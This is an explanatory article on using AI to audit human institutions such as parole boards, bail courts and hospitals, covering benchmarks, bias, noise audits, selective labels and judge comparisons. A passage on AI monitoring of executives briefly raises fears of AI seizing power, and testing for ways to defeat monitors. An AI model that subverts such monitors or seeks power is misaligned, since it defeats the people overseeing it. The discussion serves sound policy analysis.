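# Using AI to Audit Human Institutions

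## What is an AI audit of an institution?

In an AI audit of an institution, an AI system examines decisions that people in the institution have made. The institution can be a court, a hospital, a tax office, a police force or a company. The AI system, called the AI auditor, can be anything from a statistical model that predicts a single number to a language model agent that works through thousands of case files. It compares the human decisions with some standard of a correct decision and reports where the two differ. Most of the vocabulary of auditing comes from accountants and government inspectors.

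### The parts of an audit

INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, defines auditing in its standard *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) as the systematic and objective gathering of evidence to determine whether actual conditions conform to established criteria. An audit involves three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for the work under examination (the audited), and the intended users of the report, such as a parliament or the general public. Someone also has to commission the audit. A national audit office's legal mandate serves as a standing commission, whereas a hospital director who wants to know how the emergency ward sorts its patients can order an audit.

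The criteria, or benchmarks, are the standard for a correct decision, and the auditor compares the actual decision against them. INTOSAI says they should be relevant, complete, reliable and neutral. It also says users should be able to see them, since nobody can interpret a finding without knowing what the auditor measured against.

The audit ends in findings and, usually, a recommended remedy. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text for performance auditors, divides a traditional finding into the criteria (what should be the case), the condition (what is the case), the effect of the gap between them, and its cause. The recommendation is often based on the cause. An AI auditor is likely to be best at establishing the condition, because a program can compare thousands of decisions with a benchmark. The cause is harder to establish, because a table of decisions and outcomes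 may show that a board is too strict without showing whether its members are afraid of bad press or short of time.

An audit of a parole board shows how these parts work together. A parole board decides whether a prisoner who has served the minimum of a sentence such as "15 years to life" may leave prison before the maximum. It normally weighs the prisoner's behaviour and efforts to rehabilitate, the risk to the public and the opinions of victims, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) audited the New York State board. Their auditor was a machine-learning model. Their benchmark was risk, meaning that the board should release the prisoners least likely to be arrested again. They found that the board had kept many low-risk men in prison while releasing a substantial number of high-risk ones, but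 they left the remedy open.

Whether the study shows that New York's board made mistakes depends largely on the benchmark. The board may lawfully consider things other than risk, such as retribution. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge this and add that they are therefore evaluating the law as well as the board. Someone who thinks a grave crime deserves the full sentence can accept every number in the study and still deny that the board made a mistake.

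An AI audit of an institution uses AI to audit people, whereas "algorithm audit" usually means people auditing an algorithm. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a model for algorithm audits by Shea Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan, in which auditors begin with the social and technical setting where the algorithm operates and score its impact on those it affects. Such audits are relevant to an AI audit of an institution only when somebody has to check the AI auditor.

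### Five roles, from describing to deciding

An AI auditor can have very little or a great deal of power over the people it examines. Parole makes these differences in power easy to see because each case ends in a yes or no decision.

The weakest role is describing patterns in past decisions, as in the New York study. The parole board held hearings for 19,713 people between 2012 and 2015. Laqueur and Copus trained their model on 4,168 men whom it released, using 91 facts about each, such as age, sentence and arrest history, to predict any arrest and any violent felony arrest within three years. They then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and estimated that, by releasing the lowest-risk men first, the board could have more than doubled its release rate with no rise in the rate of arrests, violent or otherwise. The estimate depends on predictions about men who stayed in prison, whose conduct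 outside nobody could observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The result held when Laqueur and Copus assumed that these men were twice as risky as predicted. They describe the exercise as diagnosis and say they do not advocate using their model to guide parole decisions.

*Flagging* deals with single cases rather than patterns. A flag marks a decision or a person for a closer look and does not change the outcome by itself. Suppose the parole board refuses to release a 60-year-old man whose predicted risk is in the lowest tenth. The program puts his file on a list, and a person reads it again. The Recon Approach is a proposal to look for such cases in the transcripts of parole hearings.

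In *monitoring*, the comparison runs continuously, so that a change in the board's habits shows up early enough to act on. Human auditors already do a version of this, and INTOSAI lists real-time audits of projects among the work that audit offices may do. A monitor for a parole board might track how often each member votes for release and send an alert when one member's rate moves far from the others'.

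Describing, flagging and monitoring are diagnostic. Whatever the program reports, the board's decision stands until a person changes it.

*Algorithmic review* crosses that line. A program checks the decision after a human has made it, and can confirm or reverse it. A parole system of this kind might release a very low-risk prisoner whom the board had refused, or block a release that the board had granted. The board would still hear every case, but the program would prevail whenever the two disagreed.

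An AI forecast that reaches decision-makers before they decide is advice rather than an audit, since there is no human decision yet to examine. For example, Berk (2016) describes machine-learning forecasts that Pennsylvania's parole board helped develop, which were meant to help it make better release decisions. The state's Department of Corrections supplied data from 2010 onwards, and the method that worked best was the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

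At the far end the program *decides*, and Louisiana has come close to this. Its corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University used a $1.75 million federal grant to build a risk score called TIGER. One of its creators told ProPublica that the aim was to direct counselling and job training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend. From 2018 the parole board also considered the score among other factors. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), a university article about the project, reported that the score was at least 80% accurate and presented it as a guide for parole decisions and parole officers' work. A law that took effect in August 2024 restricted parole to prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, though some were ineligible for other reasons.

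Two men with the same score show what changed. Alonzo Allen, rated a moderate risk, went before the board in 2021. His warden praised him, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica told his story in 2025, he was driving a truck and had kept to the terms of his parole for nearly four years. Calvin Alexander, who is seventy, nearly blind and has a similar criminal history, had a hearing set for September 2024. Two months before the hearing, he received a letter saying that his rating made him ineligible. Allen's success cannot prove the score inaccurate, because most people in a moderate-risk group may well stay out of trouble. But his case does show the kind of evidence, such as a warden's praise, that the board can no longer hear from prisoners with that rating.

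TIGER scores prisoners and has never been used to audit the parole board, so Louisiana is an example of the deciding role, not of an audit. The board may still refuse parole to low-risk prisoners. For everyone else the state has reached *replacement*, where the program's output settles the decision, whether or not a human still signs it. ProPublica later counted 185 paroles in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down 78% from 858 in the previous two. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the score caused, because the same law also required unanimous votes and three years of clean conduct instead of one, Landry appointed five of the board's seven members, and the pool of eligible prisoners had been shrinking since 2020.

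### How decisions go wrong, and how audits do

*Bias* is error in one direction. For example, a board is biased if it refuses Black applicants more often than White applicants of equal risk. A gap in the raw figures suggests bias but doesn't prove it. Laqueur and Copus cite a 2016 *New York Times* analysis in which fewer than one in six Black and Hispanic men won release after a first hearing, compared with one in four White men. Differences between the cases might explain some of this gap. But Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have removed the racial gap in release rates without any increase in arrest rates, so public safety did not require it.

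*Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases. For example, the same prisoner might be released after a hearing on Monday but not after one on Tuesday, because different members sat. Louisiana assigns board members to cases at random, so over many hearings each should see a similar mix. Yet ProPublica found that two members voted for release in only about 21% of cases, while the chair did so at nearly twice that rate. The comparison is fair only if the votes come from the same period, since the law and the mix of prisoners changed. Each member may be consistent, but the board as a whole is noisy because a prisoner's outcome depends partly on which members are assigned to him. Release requires a unanimous vote, so one strict member can keep a prisoner in. In August 2025, four of five members voted to release a man named Ray Soileau, after his mother and the assistant police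 chief spoke for him, but the single vote against kept him in prison.

An audit can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a sound decision that the auditor flags as faulty. For example, a parole board refuses a man because he threatened a witness during the hearing, and the program flags the refusal because it has only his criminal record. The threat is *private information*, meaning a fact that the human decision-maker knew but that is missing from the auditor's data. A *false negative* is a faulty decision that the auditor doesn't flag. This happens if the board refuses a harmless man out of habit and an error in his arrest record makes the refusal look reasonable. Writers on risk scores apply the same two terms to predictions about prisoners, so in their work a false positive is a person whom the score rates as dangerous but who then commits no crime.

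Lowering an auditor's threshold for flagging decisions catches more of the wrong ones but also flags more of the sound ones. When wrong decisions are rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags. For example, if a hypothetical board issues 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong, an auditor that catches 80% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones will raise 40 correct flags and 95 mistaken ones. About 70% of its flags are then mistaken, even though the auditor seems quite accurate. That is tolerable if a flag only prompts someone to review the file, but much less so if each flag reverses the board's decision.

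*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as when a parole board member sees "moderate risk" on a cover sheet and denies parole without opening the file. According to ProPublica, some members of the Louisiana board turned down everyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. That fact alone doesn't show whether they trusted the score too readily or had thought the matter through. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the same board, says that a moderate score did not deter him and that he looked harder at what prisoners had accomplished. Automation bias can lead a score to replace human judgment without any change in the law.

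*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once rewards or punishments depend on it. If a governor judges a parole board by how many of the people it releases commit new crimes, the board can improve its record by releasing almost nobody. Computer scientists have a formal model of such gaming, in which people spend money or effort to change a classifier's inputs.

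### What auditing did to organisations before AI

Human auditors ran into these problems long before anyone used machines for the work. The best-known account is Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997). Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined what he called an explosion of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America from the early 1980s. Audits now covered medicine, the environment, teaching and many other areas, as well as company accounts. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and asked what the auditing achieved.

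Power's answer begins with a gap between what audits promise and what auditors can do. In *The System Cannot Fail*, a short review of Power's book, Bruen (2010) explains how Power separates the operations of an audit, the gathering of evidence, from the values and goals of the programmes that demand it. Power starts with financial auditing. After a scandal or a corporate collapse, people dispute what auditors were supposed to detect, and the ambiguity lets auditors tell a story that justifies their procedures. Routine checks and close attention to performance measures can then keep the audit system credible while the audited organisation learns nothing, which is what the book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to.

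An audit can also change the institution it examines. To pass, an organisation needs written objectives, standard forms and records that an auditor can inspect, and staff rearrange their work to produce them. *Made to Measure*, an essay on the ethics of measurement in healthcare, summarises Power's view as being that audit actively reshapes organisations to fit its own requirements, and argues that continuous measurement may do the same to medicine by changing what counts as good care. *Coding for quality?*, a study based on interviews with 56 doctors, nurses and coordinators at five Norwegian hospitals, applies similar reasoning to cancer treatment. Norwegian hospitals report codes as patients move along a standard pathway, and the study argues that these codes, which serve as the audit, shape the care. A parole board under audit might likewise start to favour what its forms record, such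 as completed courses, over a change of character that members can only judge face to face.

Power did not want to abolish auditing, and Bruen stresses Power's view that monitoring and evaluation can greatly help organisations. Bruen also found that the book lacked empirical support in places. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised. The book concentrated on the United Kingdom. It tended to select cases where audit had already had the effects in question, which makes it a poor guide to how common those effects are. It also offered no theory of how those effects persist and change. Power has since proposed one based on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a transaction to its origin. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) also asks whether digital technology requires changes to the argument,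 now that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring.

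## Why do people propose AI as an auditor?

People propose AI auditors to address different faults in human institutions, and some of their arguments support auditing much better than others. Some lawyers and economists worry that nobody can prove why an official made a particular decision. Critics of the criminal courts object that researchers score defendants but not judges. Psychologists have found that experts in the same office disagree far more than their managers think. And some people who worry about advanced AI want AI to monitor executives and politicians, because hardly anyone else can.

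### Hidden motives and open algorithms

The argument about motives comes from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). American law forbids *disparate treatment*, which means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. To prove it, a court has to find out why the decision-maker acted, which is often very hard because people lie about their motives and often don't know them. In experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet they kept denying that the others had made any difference. A hiring manager who says he simply picked good workers may also be mistaken about his motives.

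Statistics provide only part of the evidence an auditor needs. When two economists sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs that differed only in the name, the CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. This is good evidence of discrimination in the labour market, but it doesn't show that a particular employer rejected a particular applicant because of race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia cited statistics on race and capital punishment, but the US Supreme Court required proof of discrimination in his own case.

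An algorithm leaves better evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a program that learns from a firm's past workers which applicants are likely to do well. They divide it into a *trainer*, which learns from the data, and a *screener*, the formula the trainer produces to score applicants. People choose the outcome the trainer predicts, the facts about applicants it may use, and the procedure and past cases it learns from. These choices determine the screener, so any gap between men and women in the scores must come from one of the choices or from differences that already existed outside the firm.

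Suppose a woman applies for a sales job and the firm's program ranks her too low for an interview. Her lawyers can change one fact in her application and run the program again to see whether her rank changes, which nobody can do with a manager's judgment. This test can miss discrimination, because a program that isn't given an applicant's sex can still rely on something correlated with it. The lawyers can also ask why the firm chose to have the program predict punctual attendance instead of sales. If the firm answers that it values punctuality most, they may find evidence against that in years of its own performance reviews.

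All of this requires new rules that make firms store the training data and the program, and let outsiders experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Sunstein (2020), writing with the same co-authors, likewise says that algorithms can help to detect discrimination if legal and regulatory systems change in the right way.

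The argument, then, is that discrimination is easier to prove when a program takes part in the decision. Courts need to know why a firm chose one person over another, and people can't or won't tell them. A program's designers, by contrast, must specify what it should predict, and anyone with access can test how it responds. This seems right if firms keep the records, but the argument compares people and programs as decision-makers. A program makes only its own part of the decision easier to inspect, so it doesn't help with a manager who still chooses by instinct. By itself, the argument is a reason to let an algorithm make the decision, or at least structure it, which is a step towards replacing human decision-makers. It gives no reason to think that an AI can audit people who still decide for themselves.

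Kleinberg and colleagues consider mixed systems, in which a person may override the program. The records would show each override, so an auditor would know which decisions to examine first, but would still not know the motive for each override. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically, to manage conflicting pressures from their institutions. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, a critique of such scores, cites a study of Kentucky judges, who did not always use the scores and differed in how they used them. Movva suggests that a judge might cite the score only when it agrees with an opinion the judge already holds.

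An auditor could instead look for a simple rule that reproduces decisions people have already made. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, did this for 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After a bail hearing, these magistrates recommend either a personal bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying, or cash bail. The researchers used 22,361 cases to build decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about things like age, pending cases and earlier warrants. Many trees can fit the same magistrate about equally well, so they generated all the trees that fit each magistrate well. Trees no more than five questions deep matched at least 85% of the decisions made by each of 17 magistrates.

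That figure makes the trees look more accurate than they were, because Manchanda and colleagues first set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, which were between 2% and 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicts refusal would match more than four in five decisions. The unexplained cases may be more informative. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Programs that read hearing transcripts, as the Recon Approach proposes for parole, might recover some of those details.

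Even a perfect decision tree would describe how a magistrate behaves but not why. If age predicts refusal, the magistrate may care about age or about something that is correlated with it. Kleinberg and colleagues give much the same warning about the predictors in any such model.

A better approach may be to stop asking about motive. Some American civil rights laws also restrict *disparate impact*, where a practice burdens one group more than others without adequate justification, whatever its purpose. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to develop a statistical method that flags decisions favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent. The method works on human decisions as they stand, so it supports auditing more directly than the argument from transparency does. However,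 it needs a defensible account of who counts as similarly qualified.

### Turning the risk score on judges

Courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. In *Studying up* (2020), Barabas, Doyle and colleagues proposed that researchers turn to studying the people who hold power over defendants. The term "studying up" comes from anthropology, where it means studying people in authority.

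To show what they meant, they built a risk score for judges, which they describe in *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*. Scores for defendants commonly predict "failure to appear" in court, so the team predicted a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of an arrest, and must review the decision if the defendant can't pay and is still in jail 24 hours later. The team therefore counted any bail decision that left someone in jail for more than 48 hours as a failure to adhere, reasoning that the judge had detained the person on unaffordable bail without due process. They also looked up personal facts about the judges online, including age, marital status and education, because courts collect such facts about defendants but not about judges.

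The team tried several types of model, and the best had an AUC of 79%. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in a failure than to a randomly chosen case that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, the team gave 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants, and 65% for another such score, COMPAS. The COMPAS figure is for accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, so comparing it with an AUC shows little. The comparison with the Public Safety Assessment is fairer, but the team's model predicts what judges do in court, while the Public Safety Assessment predicts what defendants do after release, which may be harder to predict.

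Agwunobi, Barabas and colleagues did not intend courts to use the score in *Judicial Risk Assessment*, which rates judges' risk of violating the Constitution. They call it a "speculative project" that "flipped the script", and Movva describes it as more of a thought exercise than a practical tool. A judge who objects that his marital status is no reason to suspect him of violating the Constitution has understood the point, because defendants can make the same objection to their own scores.

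We can learn a good deal from arrest records about what police officers and prosecutors do, and perhaps less about the people arrested. Movva takes this point from a 2018 statement by more than a hundred civil rights and community organisations, and concludes that data science should examine the justice system instead of trying to measure a person's criminality. Movva also argues for studying judges, noting that in New York City the strictest were more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient. The computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies and two co-authors used the same figure to argue for giving judges an algorithm.

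As a benchmark, the 48-hour rule avoids the selective labels problem of the New York parole study, because records show how long each defendant stayed in jail. But it measures only the length of the stay, so a judge who held a careful second hearing and found good reason to leave the bail unchanged would count the same as one who never looked at the case again.

The team's main difficulty was getting access to data. They had obtained the court records for an earlier study of bail decisions, but that study stopped when the state decided that using its own data to ask questions about judges was too politically risky. They later reused the data for the risk score. An AI auditor would often have the same problem, because the institution it audits usually holds the records.

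### Measuring disagreement

A *noise audit* avoids part of this difficulty by creating its own data. It deliberately gives the same case to different decision-makers and compares their answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein recommend such audits in their book *Noise* (2021). An earlier article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, also titled *Noise*, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

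Kahneman's interest in the subject began with an audit of an insurance company, which he describes in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The company wrote realistic examples of routine but expensive cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. Fifty underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, priced each case. The auditor measures how far two underwriters differ by dividing the difference between their prices by the average of the two. If one asks $9,500 and the other $16,700, the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so they differ by 55%.

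That was the median difference between the company's underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. The company's executives had expected about 10%, as Kahneman recalls in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. In a later survey described in *Noise*, 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much expert judgments vary, and their median answer was also 10%. The insurer's executives were clearly wrong about their own staff. It is less clear whether the other executives were wrong about theirs, because one insurer's results don't show how noisy a bank or a hospital is.

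Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* reports Kahneman's argument that high and low prices don't cancel out, because the insurer has probably made two mistakes. At $9,500 it may be selling the policy too cheaply, and at $16,700 it may lose the customer.

Unlike the parole study, a noise audit needs no benchmark for the correct decision. The average squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of their bias plus the square of their noise. Bias is the distance between the average judgment and the correct one, and noise is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the judgments spread around their average. If the correct premium in the example is $12,000, the bias is $1,100, because the average quote is that much too high. The noise is $3,600, because each quote is that far from the average, and it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the squared error. If the correct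 premium were $15,000 instead, the bias would change but the noise would still be $3,600, so an auditor can measure noise without knowing the correct premium. For the same reason, a noise audit can't detect mistakes that everybody shares, such as fifty underwriters all overcharging women by the same amount.

An auditor can also separate different kinds of noise. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a guide based on an appendix to the book, uses *level noise* to mean differences in people's average judgments, as when one underwriter charges more than others for everything. *Pattern noise* arises when people respond differently to particular cases. For example, one underwriter may be wary of banks and another of brokers. *Occasion noise* depends on when a judgment is made. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature, and that people sometimes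 answer the same problem differently when they don't recognise it the second time.

None of this requires AI, because people write and judge the cases and the rest is simple arithmetic. AI is more useful for finding noise in real decisions, where no two cases are quite alike, so a program has to look for close matches. Manchanda and colleagues tried this with the Texas magistrates. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

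Invented cases and records of real decisions each have a weakness that the other avoids. An underwriter pricing an invented case may take less care because nobody will buy the policy, whereas a magistrate's real ruling sends someone home or keeps them in jail. But two real cases that look alike in a database may differ in ways that only the magistrates saw. With an invented case, everyone reads the same file, so private information can't explain why they disagree.

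### Watching the people at the top

Some people concerned with the risks of advanced AI want AI systems to watch chief executives and heads of government. Unlike underwriters and magistrates, these leaders have few superiors who could order an audit.

Supporters argue that a small number of leaders make decisions affecting a great many people, so better conduct at the top would do a lot of good. Human overseers need oversight too, and the chain must end with someone nobody checks. Few leaders would let another person follow them around the clock, since much of what they handle is private or secret. An AI system could read all of it and report only serious misconduct, such as bribery or deliberate deception. Supporters also believe that outsiders could test such a system thoroughly before anyone relied on it. They think organisations could eventually reach standards beyond any human team,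 such as 99.99% reliability in refusing bribes and telling the truth.

In a cautious version, the AI monitors communications and flags possible misconduct but has no power to act. Supporters also suggest that sensitive actions might need approval from both a person and an AI. This would go beyond a purely diagnostic audit, because the AI could block a decision.

The chain of overseers would still end with people, because somebody has to decide what the system reports and check that it works. Supporters would give this job to human evaluators who never see the confidential material. Evaluators can test a program again and again on invented cases of bribery or fraud, which is much harder to do with a human inspector. But to be 95% confident that a system meets a 99.99% standard, meaning that it fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, they would have to watch it handle about 30,000 independent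 cases without a failure. The cases would also have to resemble what a clever and well-advised executive might actually do.

Supporters see AI companies as natural candidates for the first AI audits. The companies have the technical skill, and their leaders' decisions matter greatly. If they claim to develop AI for the public good, it also seems reasonable to ask them to accept AI oversight of their own conduct. Under one scheme, a government would begin with strict standards of conduct and few permissions. Companies that met the standards could build more capable systems, regulators would use the improved tools themselves, and the government would then revise its rules. Because companies would help build the tools used to monitor their own directors, supporters also want independent auditors to look for ways to defeat those tools.

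*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the systems they use internally, warns that these companies may acquire capabilities traditionally associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks. They might even advise governments through their internal systems. This is a good reason to oversee the companies closely, but human inspectors with a right of access might do that too.

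Putting AI near the centre of power may seem odd to anyone who fears that AI will seize power. Supporters reply that AI systems differ widely, and that a restricted monitor is far less dangerous than an untested system in a leader's place. They add that a truly dangerous AI might gain power wherever people first deployed it, and that monitors could make institutions harder to subvert. The distinction between systems is sound, but supporters cite no trial to back their prediction about subversion.

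Another worry is that AI agents interacting strategically inside a government could produce results too complex for any human to understand. Supporters answer that human leaders are already unpredictable, and that standardisation has long made systems more reliable, from units of measurement to building codes. That precedent is weak, because anyone can read a building code, while even the developers of a large language model can't fully explain how it reaches its answers.

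People may also trust the AI monitor too much and stop paying attention themselves. Supporters concede more on this objection than on any other. They ask developers to be frank about the tools' limits, and accept that only evidence can settle whether the benefits outweigh the harm from overconfidence. Overconfidence is not inevitable, since members of Louisiana's parole board reacted to the same risk score in very different ways.

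*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests a more modest role for AI, in which it could help American courts, Congress and the public understand what government agencies do. The paper recommends a fuller record of how agencies reach decisions, court review that rewards openness, and continuing audits. Oversight might then depend less on procedure, which can make agencies slow and rigid, and more on the substance of what they do. When a decision depends on resolving a conflict between values, however, AI would clarify the choice and people would make it. Otherwise there is a risk of "values laundering", in which a moral or political choice passes for a neutral calculation. The risk is at least as great for a system that monitors politicians, because someone has to define the public interest before a program can flag a minister for acting against it.

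## When does disagreement with a model show that a human erred?

Most of these proposals assume that an auditor can recognise a mistake. This is fairly easy in tennis, where cameras show whether a ball was out, but much harder in a bail court. A judge who detains a defendant is predicting that this person would cause trouble if released, and the detention prevents anyone from checking that prediction. If a model would have released the same defendant, the judge may have made a mistake, but may also have different preferences or know something that nobody recorded (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

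### The defendants nobody released

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases, releasing 700 defendants and detaining 300 until trial. An auditor wants to know how well the judge predicts who will miss a court hearing. The auditor trains a model on the 700 released defendants, using facts such as age, charge and criminal record, and then applies it to all 1,000. The model rates 500 of them as low risk. The judge released 400 of these, and 40 of them, or 10%, missed a hearing. The judge detained the other 100. If those 100 resembled the 400, the judge unnecessarily detained about 90 people who would have come back to court.

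Nobody knows whether the 100 detained defendants resembled the 400 who were released. The judge may have detained them because many had no fixed address, which the court's database doesn't record. The records are consistent with any number of them, from none to all 100, missing a hearing if released. A larger database of the same kind wouldn't help, since it would also lack outcomes for detained defendants. A better model wouldn't help either, because the auditor can measure its accuracy only on defendants who were released.

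This is the selective labels problem, which the New York parole study also faced. A "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluators have to use data produced by the same decision system they hope to improve. The problem also arises outside the courts. A firm never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and a hospital has no test results for patients its doctors didn't test.

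### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which lets the auditor narrow the range. Suppose a more lenient judge in the same court also decides 1,000 cases. Apart from chance, the two judges' defendants should be alike, even in ways the database doesn't record. The model again rates 500 as low risk. The lenient judge releases 480 of them, and 50 miss a hearing. If the 20 detained defendants would all have missed one too, the total would be 70. So in a group of 500 low-risk defendants in this court, between 50 and 70 would miss a hearing if released.

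The strict judge's 500 defendants should include about as many who would miss court, or 50 to 70. Forty were among the 400 whom the strict judge released, so the other 10 to 30 must be among the 100 detained. That range is much narrower than 0 to 100, and it means that at least 70 of the detained defendants would have returned to court. The model predicted 10, the lowest number in the range. The detained defendants may have been up to three times as risky as the model predicted, in which case the strict judge had noticed signs of risk that the model missed.

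The auditor can also use a method called *contraction* to test whether the model chooses better than the strict judge. Suppose the lenient judge releases 850 people, and 140 of them miss a hearing. The auditor removes the 150 whom the model rates as riskiest, as if the court had detained them. This leaves 700 releases, the same number that the strict judge made. If 60 of the 150 missed a hearing, then 80 of the remaining 700 did. If 100 of the strict judge's 700 missed a hearing, the model chose better. The auditor knows what happened to everyone in this comparison because one of the two judges released each of them.

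*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study to use this method. It used records of about 750,000 defendants who went before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. Its model combined many small decision trees and used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict failure to appear in court, the one risk that New York law told judges to consider. In one simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to about 25% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to about 42% with no more failures to appear.

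The simulation assigned people who stayed in jail the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. The two headline figures therefore depend on the assumption that caused trouble in the example, though the comparison between judges helps to check it. Another finding doesn't depend on that assumption. The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. If the judges saw something reassuring in the people they released, they were wrong more often than not. Mistaken releases are generally easier to prove than mistaken detentions, because there is a record of what released defendants went on to do.

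Contraction is limited by the release rate of the most lenient judge. Laqueur and Copus note that if the most lenient member of a parole board releases 40% of applicants, the method gives no direct information about the other 60%. They couldn't use it on the New York board anyway, because their data didn't show which members had heard each case. They looked for other ways to learn about the men the board had refused.

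Of the men the parole board refused at a first hearing, 3,642 had a second one by the end of 2015. A separate model, trained to predict the board's decisions, estimated that these men had an average 20% chance of release at the first hearing. If the board had refused them because of damning facts missing from the data, far fewer than 20% should have been released at the second hearing, but 24% were. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, since up to two years passed between hearings and the men may have changed. It also bears on why the board refused them rather than on how dangerous they were.

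A better test came from 6,784 men who never won parole but left prison when their sentences ran out, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well, but it predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, and 11.7% were. These men were therefore about 30% more likely to be arrested for a violent felony than the model predicted from their records, and the board may have picked up on some of that danger. The test leaves out anyone serving a sentence like "15 years to life", which never runs out.

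The board became more lenient in 2017, perhaps under political pressure, and released 31% of applicants instead of about 20%. The model predicted that 15% of the men released that year would be arrested within twelve months, but 17.6% were. If the additional men accounted for all of the difference, they were arrested about 50% more often than predicted. The rate of violent arrests matched the prediction.

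These results explain why Laqueur and Copus also ran their estimates assuming that refused men were twice as risky as predicted. If the model's predictions were right, the board could have released 80% of applicants in 2015, instead of 20%, without raising the arrest rate among those released. If refused men were twice as risky, it could have released 49%. The gap shows how much an audit can depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved if released.

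### Facts that never reached the file

Judges and doctors have information that the model lacks, because they watch the defendant in the courtroom or examine the patient. This information can make their decisions better than the model's, but it can also make them worse, for example if a judge reads too much into a nervous manner. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the decisions that depart from the model turn out well.

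Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict emergency patients' risk of a heart attack and looked for cases where doctors' decisions about whom to test departed from the predicted risk. Missed cases are easier to detect here than in bail decisions, because a patient who goes home without a test may still have a heart attack, and later health records may show it, whereas a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a hearing.

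Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that the patients whom the model rated as high risk but doctors did not test later suffered serious harm, and some died. If the doctors had known better than the model, these patients should have stayed well. The doctors also erred in the other direction, by testing many patients whom the model rated as low risk and who gained nothing from the test.

Some of the untested patients may have been too frail for treatment, in which case a test would not have saved them. Comparing patients by risk score can't rule this out, because the score may not account for frailty. But some hospital shifts test more patients than others, partly because of staffing, and patients don't choose a shift based on how often it tests. Shifts can therefore be compared in the same way as lenient and strict judges. If high-risk patients do better when they arrive on a shift that tests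 more, the extra tests were probably worth doing. The comparison between shifts confirmed the original findings.

Finding errors in both directions also helps identify their cause. If doctors ordered too many tests simply because the hospital earned money from them, they would have little reason to skip the patients who needed one most. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors made systematic errors of judgment. They offer what they call suggestive evidence that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and pay too much attention to striking symptoms such as chest pain. An audit that counted only unnecessary tests might have led the hospital to reduce testing for all patients, which would not have helped those whom doctors were already missing.

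### Goals the model leaves out

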